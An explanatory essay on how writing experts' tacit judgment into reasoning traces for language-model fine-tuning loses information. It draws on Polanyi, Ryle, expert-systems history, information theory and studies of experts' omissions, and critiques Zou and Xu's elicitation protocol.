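# What Is Lost When Experts' Tacit Judgment Is Written Down as Reasoning to Train AI Models

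## Expert judgment, tacit knowledge and reasoning traces

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from a vast amount of ordinary text. Companies then train them further on material made for the purpose, some of it by experts such as physicians, lawyers, programmers and editors. Suppose a laboratory wants a model to judge prose as a good fiction editor does. The editor reads a manuscript, stops at a line and says "this sentence doesn't read right". An engineer asks what is wrong with it. The grammar is sound and the words are ordinary, and the editor cannot explain the problem. She can only offer another sentence and say that it is better.

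Her verdict may be very good, and other editors might agree with it at once, but it gives the laboratory almost nothing to write down. The engineer can press her for a reason and train the model on whatever she comes up with, or collect only her choices. Something is lost either way. How much that matters depends on how it affects the model's later judgments of sentences the editor has never seen.

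### Knowing more than one can tell

The editor has tacit knowledge, which a person can use in judging or acting but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the idea its name and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." The examples here come from *Tacit Knowing*, his 1962 article in a physics journal. A cyclist keeps his balance without being able to say how, and may ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong theory of it. Recognising faces is closer to the editor's case. Any description of an acquaintance fits millions of other people, yet we pick him out from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time kept a slide file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result still served only as one clue among others. Polanyi's explanation is that when we recognise a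 face or a disease, we attend to the whole and only rely on the details. If we attend to the details instead, they stop working as clues, much as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. Polanyi did think analysis was useful. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and taking a whole apart deepens our grasp of it, provided we put it together again. But no instruction fully covers how to put it back together. The pupil has to work that out by his own effort, which is why medical students learn diagnosis at the bedside as well as from textbooks.

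Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had reached a related conclusion by a different argument. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked the assumption that knowing how to do something, which is an ability, always comes down to knowing facts. In his example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises and can recite them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position in front of him or how to follow it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end. Ryle still thought it "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. But he held that giving the explanation is a different performance from exercising the skill, and a person may be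 good at one and bad at the other. Intellectualists, who hold that skill does come down to grasping truths, still dispute Ryle's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, anyone who frames the dispute in terms of inner mental representations already assumes a point he rejected.

If Polanyi is right, the editor may be unable to list what she relied on, and the engineer's written record will be incomplete from the start. Ryle's point would hold even if her list were complete and correct, because the person who received it might still be unable to use it. Neither man was writing about machines that learn from text, though, and a model in training may not resemble the dull chess player, because training can change how it handles new cases as well as what it can recite. Whether written reasons improve its judgment has to be tested by experiment.

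### Four routes from an expert to a model

The most direct approach is to write down the expert's reasoning. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is a written series of steps that leads to a judgment or answer and serves as training text for a model. In one trace, the editor might write that a long sentence first looked like a mistake because it slows the scene, but that the narrator is putting off bad news, so the delay suits him and the sentence should stay. The laboratory collects such traces and uses them for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The model predicts each trace word by word, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the expert's words more probable. Fine-tuning can use very little data and computing time. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, fine-tuned a small open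 model on about 100 traces of an expert's judgments about fiction, and the run took less than six minutes on one processor.

A trace records what the expert said, in order, including any second thoughts she voiced. It omits whatever she passed over as too obvious to mention, which can be a great deal. This is usually called the expert blind spot. A trace can also include rationalisations, which are reasons that came after the verdict and played no part in it. Nothing in the text distinguishes these from the reasons that produced the verdict.

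Preference rankings require less of the editor. She reads two passages and marks the better one. The laboratory collects many such choices, trains a second model to predict them, and then trains the language model to write what the second model scores highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each ranking records which passage the editor preferred, but not why, by how much, or which of the many differences between the passages decided her choice. The model has to infer these from many pairs. Zou and Xu argue that rankings can convey which option a person prefers but little of the reasoning behind the preference. This criticism is fair but incomplete. They are advocating a rival method, and they overlook an advantage of rankings. The editor can rank two sentences without being able to explain her choice, so the data can include judgments that would never appear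 in a reasoning trace.

A rubric is a fixed list of criteria that someone scores one by one and combines into a total, usually by weighting the scores and adding them up. The separate scores give some idea of where a passage fails, but they don't show how one criterion depends on another. A flippant tone may suit a farce and ruin a deathbed scene, yet in a weighted sum a given score for tone adds the same amount in both, whatever weights are chosen. The total also leaves out any merit that nobody listed in advance.

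Zou and Xu's dislike of rubrics comes from using one. Their team began with six criteria, split each into two or three, split some of those again, and had annotators score every decision in a story against the resulting tree. The annotators found that a verdict such as "this paragraph does not work as a whole" belonged under no single heading, and that forcing it under one distorted it. Zou and Xu conclude that any scheme of this form must damage the judgment, even one with only three criteria. Their evidence does not support so broad a claim. They report no figures for the failure, and the objection from arithmetic applies fully only where each score ignores the others, whereas a person scoring the tone of a deathbed scene already knows that it is a deathbed scene.

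Training with rewards for correct outcomes requires almost no expert opinion. The model attempts a mathematical problem or a piece of code many times, a program checks the final answer or runs the tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The expert only sets the problem and the check. The reward depends only on whether the result was right, so sound reasoning and a lucky error receive the same reward. But the model can also find methods that no expert has managed to describe. In a January 2026 essay on taste, the writer Scott Young mentions that laboratories are building environments in which AI agents learn from practice and feedback. He doubts that practice explains most of how people acquire taste, and suspects they pick it up largely by watching how a mentor reacts to good and bad work. Outcome rewards are also hard to apply to the editor's sentence, because only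 a reader like the editor can test whether it reads right.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Engineers ran into the same difficulty with experts half a century ago. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were programs that imitated a specialist's judgment by applying if-then rules, which had to come from the specialist. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes one such system, PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built it with a lung physiologist at a medical centre in San Francisco. Apart from the patient's data, PUFF relied only on a set of 55 rules that no textbook contained. One rule was roughly that if the patient has at least a mild obstruction of the airways and at least a mild defect in passing gas from the lungs to the blood, and two measures of lung volume reach set thresholds, then there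 is strong evidence, weighted at 0.9, of emphysema.

The engineers extracted the rules from 100 chosen cases and then ran the program on more cases. Some of its diagnoses were wrong, although they followed logically from the rules so far. The gaps and contradictions sometimes surprised the expert and sometimes frustrated him. Feigenbaum concluded, much as Polanyi had, that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing."

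Feigenbaum was the more hopeful of the two. In his experience, a second person could uncover this private knowledge by painstakingly analysing how the expert handled a large number of specific cases. PUFF partly supports his view. After fewer than 50 hours of work with the expert, its diagnoses on 150 new cases agreed with the expert's about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and how close a match was required. Its task was easier, however, because an instrument had already turned the patient's breathing into numbers. Across the field, getting rules out of experts was so hard that engineers called the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Some engineers instead asked experts for examples of their decisions and used a program such as Ross Quinlan's ID3 to work out rules that fitted the examples.

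Language models remove one part of the old problem because they can be trained on ordinary sentences. Nobody has to turn the expert's remarks into formal rules, and hesitations and exceptions can stay in, but experts still have to put their judgment into words.

### Zou and Xu's claim

Bo Zou and Chao Xu developed a method to address that remaining difficulty and named it after their first initials. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes how Xu, the fiction expert, talks with Zou about a single decision in a story. Zou asks a further question wherever a step seems to be missing. They then transcribe the recording and edit it into separate traces, 10 to 20 for each hour of talk. They prefer speech because experts who write tend to remove their false starts and leave only a polished conclusion. In their view, an expert who falls silent still has knowledge to share but has not yet been asked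 about it in the right way.

Even so, Zou and Xu do not expect questions to bring out everything. "Any process of making tacit expert knowledge explicit is, in principle, lossy," they wrote in May 2026, using the engineering term for compression that permanently discards some of the original, as in a JPEG photograph. The claim covers every expert and every way of asking, but Zou and Xu have worked only on fiction. They support it without measurements, by arguing that an expert's judgment draws on far more information than a few hundred traces can hold.

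They also advise that, since some loss is unavoidable, whoever makes the traces should decide what to lose and say so, instead of letting it drop unnoticed. First on their own list of deliberate omissions is an editor's judgment that "This sentence doesn't read right." They hold that nobody can turn this judgment, even in principle, into a chain of reasons that would apply to another sentence. They did not train one model with such judgments and another without them to measure the effect of leaving them out.

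## Writing judgment down as lossy compression

Whether a model loses anything when "This sentence doesn't read right" is left out depends on what counts as a loss, which Zou and Xu do not settle. They suggest that rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory concerned with how short an encoding can be for a given amount of error, would make their view more precise, but they do not work it out. Doing so requires specifying what is being compressed, who compresses it, what it is compressed into, and how to measure the loss.

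### What is being compressed

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) described the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point, "either exactly or approximately," a message selected at another. A source selects the message, a transmitter encodes it and a receiver decodes it. Shannon cared that the message came from a set of possible messages, and that the system had to work for every one of them because its designer could not know which would be sent. He considered the meaning of the message irrelevant.

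In the editor's case, the best candidate for the message is the full set of her verdicts, which can be pictured as a table with a row for every sentence she might read, in its context, and her verdict beside it. She has never seen most of these sentences, but she would have a verdict on each, and another editor's table would differ from hers. The encoder is the editor and the elicitor together, and the code is the trace they produce. The decoder is the trained model, which has to fill in the table again, including the rows that no trace mentions. Distortion is the share of cases in which the model's verdict differs from hers, with common cases counting more than rare ones.

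Zou and Xu seem to have a larger source in mind, the expert's whole "internal judgment system". If that means everything that goes on in the editor's mind as she reads, then a written account is certain to lose some of it, but the loss is not very interesting because it includes details such as whether her back hurt. A laboratory wants her verdicts, and it is much less obvious that a written account must lose any of those.

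The encoder fits the comparison worst. Running the same JPEG program twice on a photograph produces the same file. In Zou and Xu's method, Zou decides when to stop asking about a judgment, and they concede that no explicit protocol captures how he decides. Another questioner would get different traces from the same expert.

### Three cues and eight cases

Suppose an expert judges by three yes/no cues, a, b and c. For the editor, a might be that the sentence is clear, b that it suits the narrator and c that it moves the scene along. Each cue holds half the time, independently of the others, so the eight possible cases are equally likely. The expert accepts when a holds and at least one of b and c holds, which happens in three of the eight cases.

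Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy. For an outcome V whose possible values have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

H(V) = −Σ p log₂ p,

summed over the values. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a foregone conclusion has none. The expert's verdict, with probabilities of 3/8 and 5/8, has an entropy of 0.954 bits. The conditional entropy H(V|Y) is the uncertainty about V that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two,

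I(V;Y) = H(V) − H(V|Y),

or how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about V.

Suppose a trace includes some of the cues and how often the expert accepts for each combination of them. For a new case, the learner checks only those cues and guesses the more likely verdict. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) point out in *Information Theory* that this rule gives the lowest possible error rate from those cues.

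If a trace names only a, the learner rejects the four cases where a fails and accepts the four where a holds. The expert also rejects the first four, but she accepts only three of the others, rejecting the case where a holds alone. The learner therefore agrees with her in seven of the eight cases. Its uncertainty is zero when a fails and 0.811 bits when a holds, an average of 0.406 bits.

A learner does much worse with a trace that names only b. Where b fails, the expert accepts one of the four cases, so the learner rejects all four and gets three right. Where b holds, she accepts two of the four, so the learner can only guess and gets two right on average. Its expected score is five out of eight, the same as if it ignored the trace and rejected every case.

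| Cues the trace names | Agreement with the expert | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information about the verdict (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | 0.954 | 0 |
| b | 5 of 8 | 0.906 | 0.049 |
| b and c | 5 of 8 | 0.750 | 0.204 |
| a | 7 of 8 | 0.406 | 0.549 |
| a and b | 7 of 8 | 0.250 | 0.704 |
| a, b and c | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0.954 |

The trace that names b and c is longer than the one that names a, and everything in it is true, but it doesn't improve agreement at all. Adding b to a trace that already names a leaves agreement at seven in eight but reduces the remaining uncertainty from 0.406 bits to 0.25. With a alone, the learner has some doubt about all four cases in which a holds, while with a and b it is sure of two of them and can only guess at the other two.

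Whether that is an improvement depends on what the learner has to do. If it must answer every case and all mistakes are equally bad, knowing about b doesn't help. If it can pass doubtful cases back to the expert, knowing about b lets it agree with her completely by passing back two cases instead of four. If wrongly accepting is five times as bad as wrongly rejecting, a learner that knows only about a should reject everything and so misses all three good cases, while one that also knows about b can safely accept when both hold and misses only one. How lossy a trace is therefore depends on which measure of distortion we choose.

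Uncertainty does set a minimum error rate. Fano's inequality, which Polyanskiy and Wu prove, implies that for a yes/no verdict the entropy of the error rate is at least as large as the remaining uncertainty. With 0.406 bits left, the learner must be wrong at least 8.1 per cent of the time, and with 0.25 bits at least 4.2 per cent. The actual error rate is 12.5 per cent in both cases, even though the minimum is lower in the second.

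These quantities are also averages. Learning whether b holds lowers the uncertainty about the verdict on average, but learning that b does hold in a particular case raises it from 0.954 bits to a full bit. The theorem that extra information never increases conditional entropy likewise concerns averages, taken under the true probabilities. It therefore doesn't guarantee that an informative trace can't leave the model more uncertain, although Zou and Xu cite it as a "mathematical guarantee" of this. A model's probabilities can be wrong, and training can make them worse. Zou and Xu's fine-tuned model gave the actual continuations of published stories a lower probability than the original model did.

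### The limits on encoding and training

How short can a code be if some error is acceptable? Shannon answered this in 1959 with the rate-distortion function, which TU Berlin's *The Rate-Distortion Function* defines as the least mutual information between the original X and its reconstruction X̂, over all encodings that keep the average distortion within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), subject to average distortion ≤ D.

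Suppose a learner knows nothing about the expert's rule. Eight cases with two possible verdicts each give 256 possible tables, and if all are equally likely, the learner needs eight bits to identify the expert's table. If the learner may get one case in eight wrong on average, the formula gives a minimum of about 3.7 bits. Going from seven-eighths agreement to full agreement therefore takes more than half of the eight bits, which is a good argument for tolerating some loss.

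The formula also helps in judging Zou and Xu's claim that a few hundred traces are too small to hold an expert's judgment. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about half redundant, which works out at roughly 2.4 bits a character, so a 300-word trace can hold about 4,000 bits, plenty for a rule with three cues. But a table for 30 yes/no cues has over a billion rows, and if the verdicts followed no pattern, recording them would take more than a quarter of a million such traces. Real judgment is presumably much more regular than that, but nobody knows how much more, so the size of the traces doesn't show whether the claim is right. For tacit knowledge, what the editor can put into words is probably a tighter limit than the length of the trace.

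What the trace leaves out, training cannot put back. Suppose X influences Y, and Y influences Z, but X has no other connection with Z. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Xie's Duke University course notes, *Lecture 4*, state that "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The two-line proof splits the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways, either as what Y carries plus what Z adds, or as what Z carries plus what Y adds. Z adds nothing once Y is known, so the total equals what Y carries, and Z cannot carry more than that.

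Here X is the expert's table of verdicts, Y is the trace and Z is the trained model. If the model learns about the expert only through the trace, it cannot contain more information about her judgment than the trace does, whatever its size and however long it trains. The limit is higher if the model is also trained on other evidence of her judgment, such as her published reviews or her choices between passages. The inequality limits only the model's information about her, so the model could still make better judgments than she does by learning from something else, such as which books readers finished.

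The inequality also allows equality, which counts against the strongest reading of Zou and Xu's claim. In Xie's example, someone tosses a bent coin a thousand times and reports only the number of heads. The report leaves out the order of the results but keeps all the information the tosses gave about how bent the coin is. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Similarly, a trace that named all three cues and explained how they combine would omit nearly everything in the expert's head, but a reader could still work out all her verdicts from it. Information theory cannot settle whether real experts' judgment ever allows such a summary, because that depends on the experts.

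### What the model already knows

A learner with prior knowledge, which information theorists call side information, can learn from a shorter message. Suppose the learner has read about similar experts and knows that they all require one of the cues and at least one of the other two. It is unsure only which cue is essential. That leaves three tables out of 256, so its uncertainty about the expert drops from eight bits to about 1.6. A trace stating only that a is essential is now enough for it to agree with her in all eight cases. Even without a trace, it could accept whenever two or more cues hold, and it would be wrong only when b and c hold without a. It would then agree with her in seven cases out of eight, the same score that the learner without side information ended with.

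A pretrained language model has already read a huge amount about fiction, so a short trace may be enough for it where an untrained network would need far more. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) show how much a model can gain from very little information. They had a small Claude model attempt problems in mathematics, science and programming, ask a larger model yes/no questions, and revise its answers. With at most ten replies of one bit each, the small model closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two on standard benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Ten bits can't contain a worked solution, so presumably the replies mostly helped the small model choose among ideas it already had, and helped less where it had fewer good ones.

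The result applies only partly to expert traces. The questions came from the small model, so they could target whatever it was missing. In Zou and Xu's method, a person asks the questions, and what puzzles Zou may be quite different from what the model lacks. In theory, the sender doesn't need to see what the receiver knows. David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved in 1973 that, for exact reproduction of long messages, a sender who cannot see the receiver's side information can make the code as short as one who can. But whoever designs the code has to know how the message and the side information are statistically related, and nobody knows how an editor's judgment is related to what a language model has already learned.

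As a practical substitute, Zou and Xu propose that the laboratory check, before collecting traces, what probabilities the model already gives to the options at each decision in a story. If the model gives the expert's choice a high probability, a trace there would add little. They would use the expert's time on decisions where the model's probabilities are spread across the options or concentrated on a wrong one. They take the value of a trace to be proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's probabilities and the model's, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. When the expert is certain of her choice, the divergence depends only on the probability the model gave that choice. The divergence is 0.07 bits if that probability is 95 per cent, one bit if it is 50 per cent and 3.3 bits if it is 10 per cent.

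This is a sensible way to find the model's weak points, and it requires only the expert's verdict, not her reasons. But it measures how much the model has to learn at a given point, which is different from how much it can learn there from a trace. The sentence that "doesn't read right" might well get the highest score even if the model could learn little from its trace.

### Losses that change no decision

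In the three-cue example, a learner that already knew about cue a gained information from cue b but gave no better answers. *Building compressed causal models of the world*, by Kinney and Lombrozo, presents a theory of causal explanation that covers such cases. It holds that a shorter explanation is better as long as the information it drops would not have changed what the person using it decides to do. One of the paper's examples is a pigeon that pecks at coloured targets. If its trainers taught it to peck at anything red, then "it pecks because the target is red" leaves out the exact shade and loses nothing useful. If they taught it to peck only at scarlet, the same explanation leaves out something that anyone trying to make the pigeon peck would need.

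Six studies with 2,364 participants tested this, and the participants' preferences fitted the theory. People liked compressed descriptions, disliked losing information, and minded the loss less when the lost information was irrelevant to their decision. The studies are good evidence of what people want from a summary, but they involved simple causal claims and don't show that an expert can tell which parts of her own judgment are safe to drop.

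The theory also assumes that we know which decision a trace will be used for, and we may not. A laboratory might use the same trace to train one model to rank drafts, another to repair sentences and a third to write new ones. Suppose the task is to repair a case in which only a holds. A model trained on a alone can't detect the fault. If the model is also trained on b, which was worthless for giving verdicts, it can add b to the case and ensure that the expert will accept the result.

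Conklin explains in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that JPEG's designers discarded fine variations in colour because they knew their files were for human eyes, which are not very sensitive to such variations. Someone choosing what to drop from a reasoning trace has a harder problem, because they have no comparable knowledge of what a model can do without.

### Where the comparison strains

Anyone can compare a compressed photograph with the original, but nobody has a copy of the editor's full table of verdicts. A laboratory can only sample it, by showing her new cases and comparing her verdicts with the model's. If they agree on about 87 of 100 cases, the true rate of agreement is probably within six or seven points of 87%. This is precise enough to distinguish the trace that names a from the one that names b, but not to detect a small improvement.

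The figure of seven in eight also assumed that all eight cases were equally common. If a held alone in half of all cases, the same trace would lead the learner to agree with the expert only half the time. Such cases can easily become more common. Writers who learn that clarity gets a sentence accepted will produce clear sentences with no other merit, and so will a model optimised against the partial rule. Conklin gives the example of an MP3 of a dog whistle. The format is built for sounds that people can hear, so it would probably discard the whistle, which is the only sound in the recording. With ordinary compression, a poor guess about the material often just makes the file larger. When Rinberg and colleagues adapted a model to conversations on one topic, it compressed further conversations on that topic to 9 per cent of their original size. Models adapted to other topics compressed them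 to 13 per cent, and every word was still recoverable. With a trace, a poor guess about future cases leads to wrong verdicts, and the laboratory may not find out.

Finally, some of what a trace loses may not be worth keeping. Suppose the expert follows her rule but slips at random one time in ten, because she is tired or distracted. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would agree with 90 per cent of her verdicts. If she judged the same cases twice, she would agree with herself only 82 per cent of the time. The measure of distortion would count the model's 10 per cent disagreement as loss, although the model had lost only her mistakes. This is one reason simple models of judges have sometimes been more accurate than the judges.

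Some departures from the written rule may come from tacit knowledge that the trace failed to capture, rather than from slips of this kind. Showing her the same cases again, after she has had time to forget them, would help distinguish the two. Random slips will mostly not recur, so if she rejects the same sentence again, against her own stated rule, she is probably responding to something she never told the elicitor.

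## Losing information unknowingly and losing it by choice

If the editor keeps rejecting sentences that her own stated rule would accept, her trace is missing something that neither she nor the elicitor noticed when they made it. Zou and Xu call this passive loss, defined as "not knowing what was dropped". In active loss, whoever makes the traces chooses which information to leave out. Zou and Xu intend their own three exclusions (sensory intuitions, personal preferences and working habits) to be active losses.

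Their definition doesn't say who has to know about a loss for it to count as active. An editor may skip a point on purpose because she thinks it would confuse the engineer, and tell nobody. The laboratory can't distinguish that omission from one she never noticed. For the laboratory's purposes, then, a loss is active only if someone records the choice. Zou and Xu partly meet that standard. They name the kinds of judgment they exclude, but they also keep every trace that comes naturally out of their dialogues, so the excluding presumably happens earlier, when Zou decides what to ask about. They don't report how much he passed over.

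A trace can also contain an invention, something that played no part in the judgment, usually because the expert rationalised. The remedies for loss do not fix this. In the earlier example, the expert accepts when cue a holds along with b or c, and a learner whose trace names only a matches her decisions 87.5 per cent of the time. Suppose she adds, sincerely but wrongly, that she also requires d, for instance that the sentence is short, and that d holds half the time regardless of the other cues. A learner that accepts only when a and d both hold matches her decisions 75 per cent of the time, so the longer trace is worse than the shorter one. Even an honest list of what the trace omits would not reveal this problem.

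### The case for choosing

Zou and Xu argue for active loss in a few sentences. Filled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every trace omits something.
2. The omissions that nobody notices are not random. They fall mostly on what has become automatic for the expert.
3. People can check a declared omission and make up for it, which they cannot do with an omission they don't know about.
4. So whoever makes the traces should choose what to omit, and declare it.

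Every trace omits something, but an omission need not change any verdict. The claim about automatic skill matters more, because it affects whether collecting more traces would help. If omissions were random, a laboratory could deal with them that way. Even if each trace had a 70 per cent chance of leaving out a given step, ten traces of similar decisions would all leave it out only about 3 per cent of the time. But if the expert skips the same step every time, additional traces will not supply it.

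In support, Zou and Xu cite the expert blind spot. They credit *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (Nathan and Petrosino, 2003) with showing how experience turns step-by-step reasoning into automatic recognition, until the expert can report only a conclusion. That study instead asked 48 trainee teachers to judge which algebra problems pupils would find difficult. Trainees who were more advanced in mathematics were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve problems put in words, which doesn't match how pupils perform.

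Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001), in *Expert Blind Spot*, had already described the same pattern among working teachers. Pupils who had finished a year of algebra solved more than half of the verbal problems but fewer than 30 per cent of the equations. Thirty middle school teachers ranked the problems by difficulty quite accurately. The ranking by 39 high school teachers, who had generally studied more mathematics, was unrelated to the pupils' results. Lo (2006), in *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, repeated the trainee study with 40 people and found the same tendency, although one mathematically strong trainee he interviewed did not share the blind spot.

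These teachers misjudged learners, which is different from leaving steps out of an explanation, but the finding still complicates Zou and Xu's argument. Whoever decides what to drop from a trace has to guess what the learner can do without, and expertise seems to make people worse at guessing this, at least when the learner is a child. To support the claim that experts omit steps, Nathan and colleagues cite older research in which experts and novices thought aloud. Novices work through deliberate steps that they can remember afterwards, while experts perform steps automatically and so have less to report.

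### What surgeons leave out

Surgery provides better evidence, because researchers can list the steps of a procedure and count how many an expert mentions. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons, all with a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. One researcher then took each surgeon back through the film in structured interviews (cognitive task analysis). She used their answers to draw up a checklist of 26 steps and another of 14 or 16 decisions (the paper gives both figures), then compared the surgeons' original commentary with both checklists.

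*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Three experts taught it on film, and the researchers recruited three more surgeons to help establish a full list of 46 steps. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt in the femoral artery. Four described it from memory, five had instruments and visual aids, and one went through the structured interview.

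| Procedure | Steps left out | Steps without an account of how to do them | Decisions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 39–54% | 50–74% | 57–75% |
| Cricothyrotomy | 51% | 87% | 73% |
| Femoral artery shunt, unaided | not reported | not reported | nearly 70% |

So even good teachers who were trying to be complete left out most of the decisions. Sullivan and colleagues attribute this to automaticity, in which practice turns knowledge of facts into a procedure that runs outside awareness, and the surgeon loses access to its parts. The surgeons said what to do more often than how to do it, which fits this explanation.

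Automaticity does not explain every omission. Some items on the colonoscopy lists, such as removing polyps or choosing between a hot and a cold snare, arise only with some patients, so a surgeon may have skipped them because there was nothing to remove. In the cricothyrotomy study, the experts left out 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge items, and it isn't obvious that such knowledge becomes automatic as hand movements do. The colonoscopy study also had only three surgeons, one analyst and no accepted list of steps to check against.

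The researchers listed only items that a surgeon had mentioned when asked, so every omission they counted was of something a surgeon could put into words. The lists therefore exclude tacit knowledge in the strict sense, and the true losses are probably larger than the table suggests. In the cricothyrotomy study, prompting raised the share of listed steps that experts described from 44 to 66 per cent, so about a third were still missing. The colonoscopy interviews and their analysis took about 30 hours of work.

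Missing content seems to hold learners back. According to *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, lessons based on structured interviews consistently work better than experts' unaided explanations, and more specific content accounts for more of the advantage than better lesson design does.

The golf experiments in *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution* test more directly whether automaticity is the cause. Experienced golfers remembered less about particular putts than novices did. When the researchers gave the experienced golfers an S-shaped, oddly weighted putter that disrupted their usual stroke, they could describe their putts at length, but they putted less accurately if they had to listen for words in a recording at the same time. The same golfers could report more once their skill was no longer automatic.

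In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson had 52 golfers think aloud while putting, and the more skilled golfers voiced more thoughts than the less skilled. This seems to conflict with an earlier experiment in which novices recalled about two more steps than experts. Arsal and colleagues criticise that experiment because golfers were told to describe a putt so that a friend could copy it, which invites an explanation instead of a report of what went through their minds. But in their own study, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many thoughts they voiced about the mechanics of the stroke. The extra thoughts concerned other things, so skilled golfers may still be able to report their planning even where the movement is hard to describe.

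If editing resembles putting, the editor could tell the elicitor that she weighed the pace of the scene against the narrator's character, but not what made her stop at the sentence. This extrapolates a long way from a result about golf. The surgical studies at least involve decisions, and they make it reasonable to believe that experts' unnoticed omissions follow a pattern, whether or not automaticity fully explains it.

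### Making up for a known gap

Suppose the elicitor gets only part of the three-cue rule and writes "accept when a and b both hold" as if it were complete. The learner wrongly rejects the case where a and c hold without b, and nothing in the trace shows that the rule is incomplete. If the elicitor adds that the verdict depends on something unrecorded when a holds without b, the learner still has no information about c, but it can identify which two of the eight cases to pass back to the expert.

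*Mind the Gap* (2025) shows the benefit of knowing where steps are missing from mathematical solutions. The researchers first removed steps from worked solutions and trained models on what was left. The most severe cuts lowered accuracy by up to 27.83 per cent. The researchers then deleted one to three steps from most of a set of 588,000 solutions and trained a model to find each gap and write the missing steps. Using this model to fill gaps in existing training data raised the average scores of models trained on that data by up to 5.87 percentage points. In one comparison, inserting steps where the repair model had found gaps raised the average score by 3.39 points, while inserting steps at random raised it by 0.64.

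The researchers could train the repair model only because they had made the gaps themselves and kept what they took out. The gaps were also in mathematics, where a capable model can often work out a missing step from the steps around it. When an editor says that a sentence doesn't read right and offers a better one, her remark and her revision don't determine the missing reason. Declaring the omission shows the laboratory where to collect other evidence, such as more of her choices between sentences, but it doesn't supply the reason.

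### How JPEG chooses what to lose

Zou and Xu compare their exclusions to what JPEG discards, but the way JPEG chooses what to discard makes the comparison less flattering to them. A JPEG encoder divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It divides the amount of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result. If the amount is 30 and the divisor is 10, the file stores a 3 and the viewer's software restores the 30, but if the divisor is 100, the result rounds to zero and the pattern disappears.

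The numbers in the table come from experiments on people. The standard (ISO/IEC, 1993) includes two example tables "based on psychovisual thresholding", which means measuring how strong a pattern has to be before a viewer can see it. The standard does not require a particular table. Watson explains in *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images* that the user supplies one, and it is stored with the compressed image. Every JPEG file therefore records exactly how coarsely the encoder rounded each pattern. This is a much fuller form of active loss than Zou and Xu's, because it rests on measurement and anyone who has the file can look up the choices.

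Even then, the choices suit only some uses. ISO/IEC warn that the example tables are "not necessarily suitable for any particular application". *The JPEG Still Picture Compression Standard* (Wallace, 1991) lists medical imaging as one application, and there a radiologist may be looking for a faint detail whose loss most viewers would not notice.

Nobody has such a table for judgment. To make one, a laboratory would have to remove one kind of reason at a time from a large set of traces, train a model on each version and measure how far its agreement with the expert fell. Zou and Xu report only, without figures, that a model learns more efficiently from traces in which some consideration changes the expert's mind than from plain descriptive statements. The nearest available test would be to remove one of the three kinds of knowledge they say a set of traces must cover, about craft, about readers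 and about how the world works, and then retrain. They refuse to do this because it would split up a judgment the expert made as a whole. This is a weak reason, since they could leave out whole traces without splitting any judgment. A table for models would also go out of date, because each new model has learned different things, whereas human eyesight stays much the same.

A deeper mismatch is that JPEG drops what the receiver can't detect, while Zou and Xu drop judgments like "This sentence doesn't read right" because the expert can't explain them. Their only basis for claiming that such judgments offer a model almost nothing to learn is that the expert can't give reusable reasons. The people who eventually read the model's prose may be very sensitive to sentences that don't read right.

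### Spending the expert's time where the model disagrees

Zou and Xu's rule of spending the expert's time where her probabilities diverge most from the model's is closer to JPEG, because it starts by measuring the receiver. For options x, the divergence in bits is

D_KL(P_expert ‖ P_model) = Σ P_expert(x) log₂ [P_expert(x) / P_model(x)].

Suppose a scene could continue in two ways, and the editor gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence then depends on the model as follows.

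| Model's probabilities | Term for the option she favours | Term for the other option | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.074 | −0.058 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.763 | −0.232 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 2.853 | −0.317 | 2.54 |

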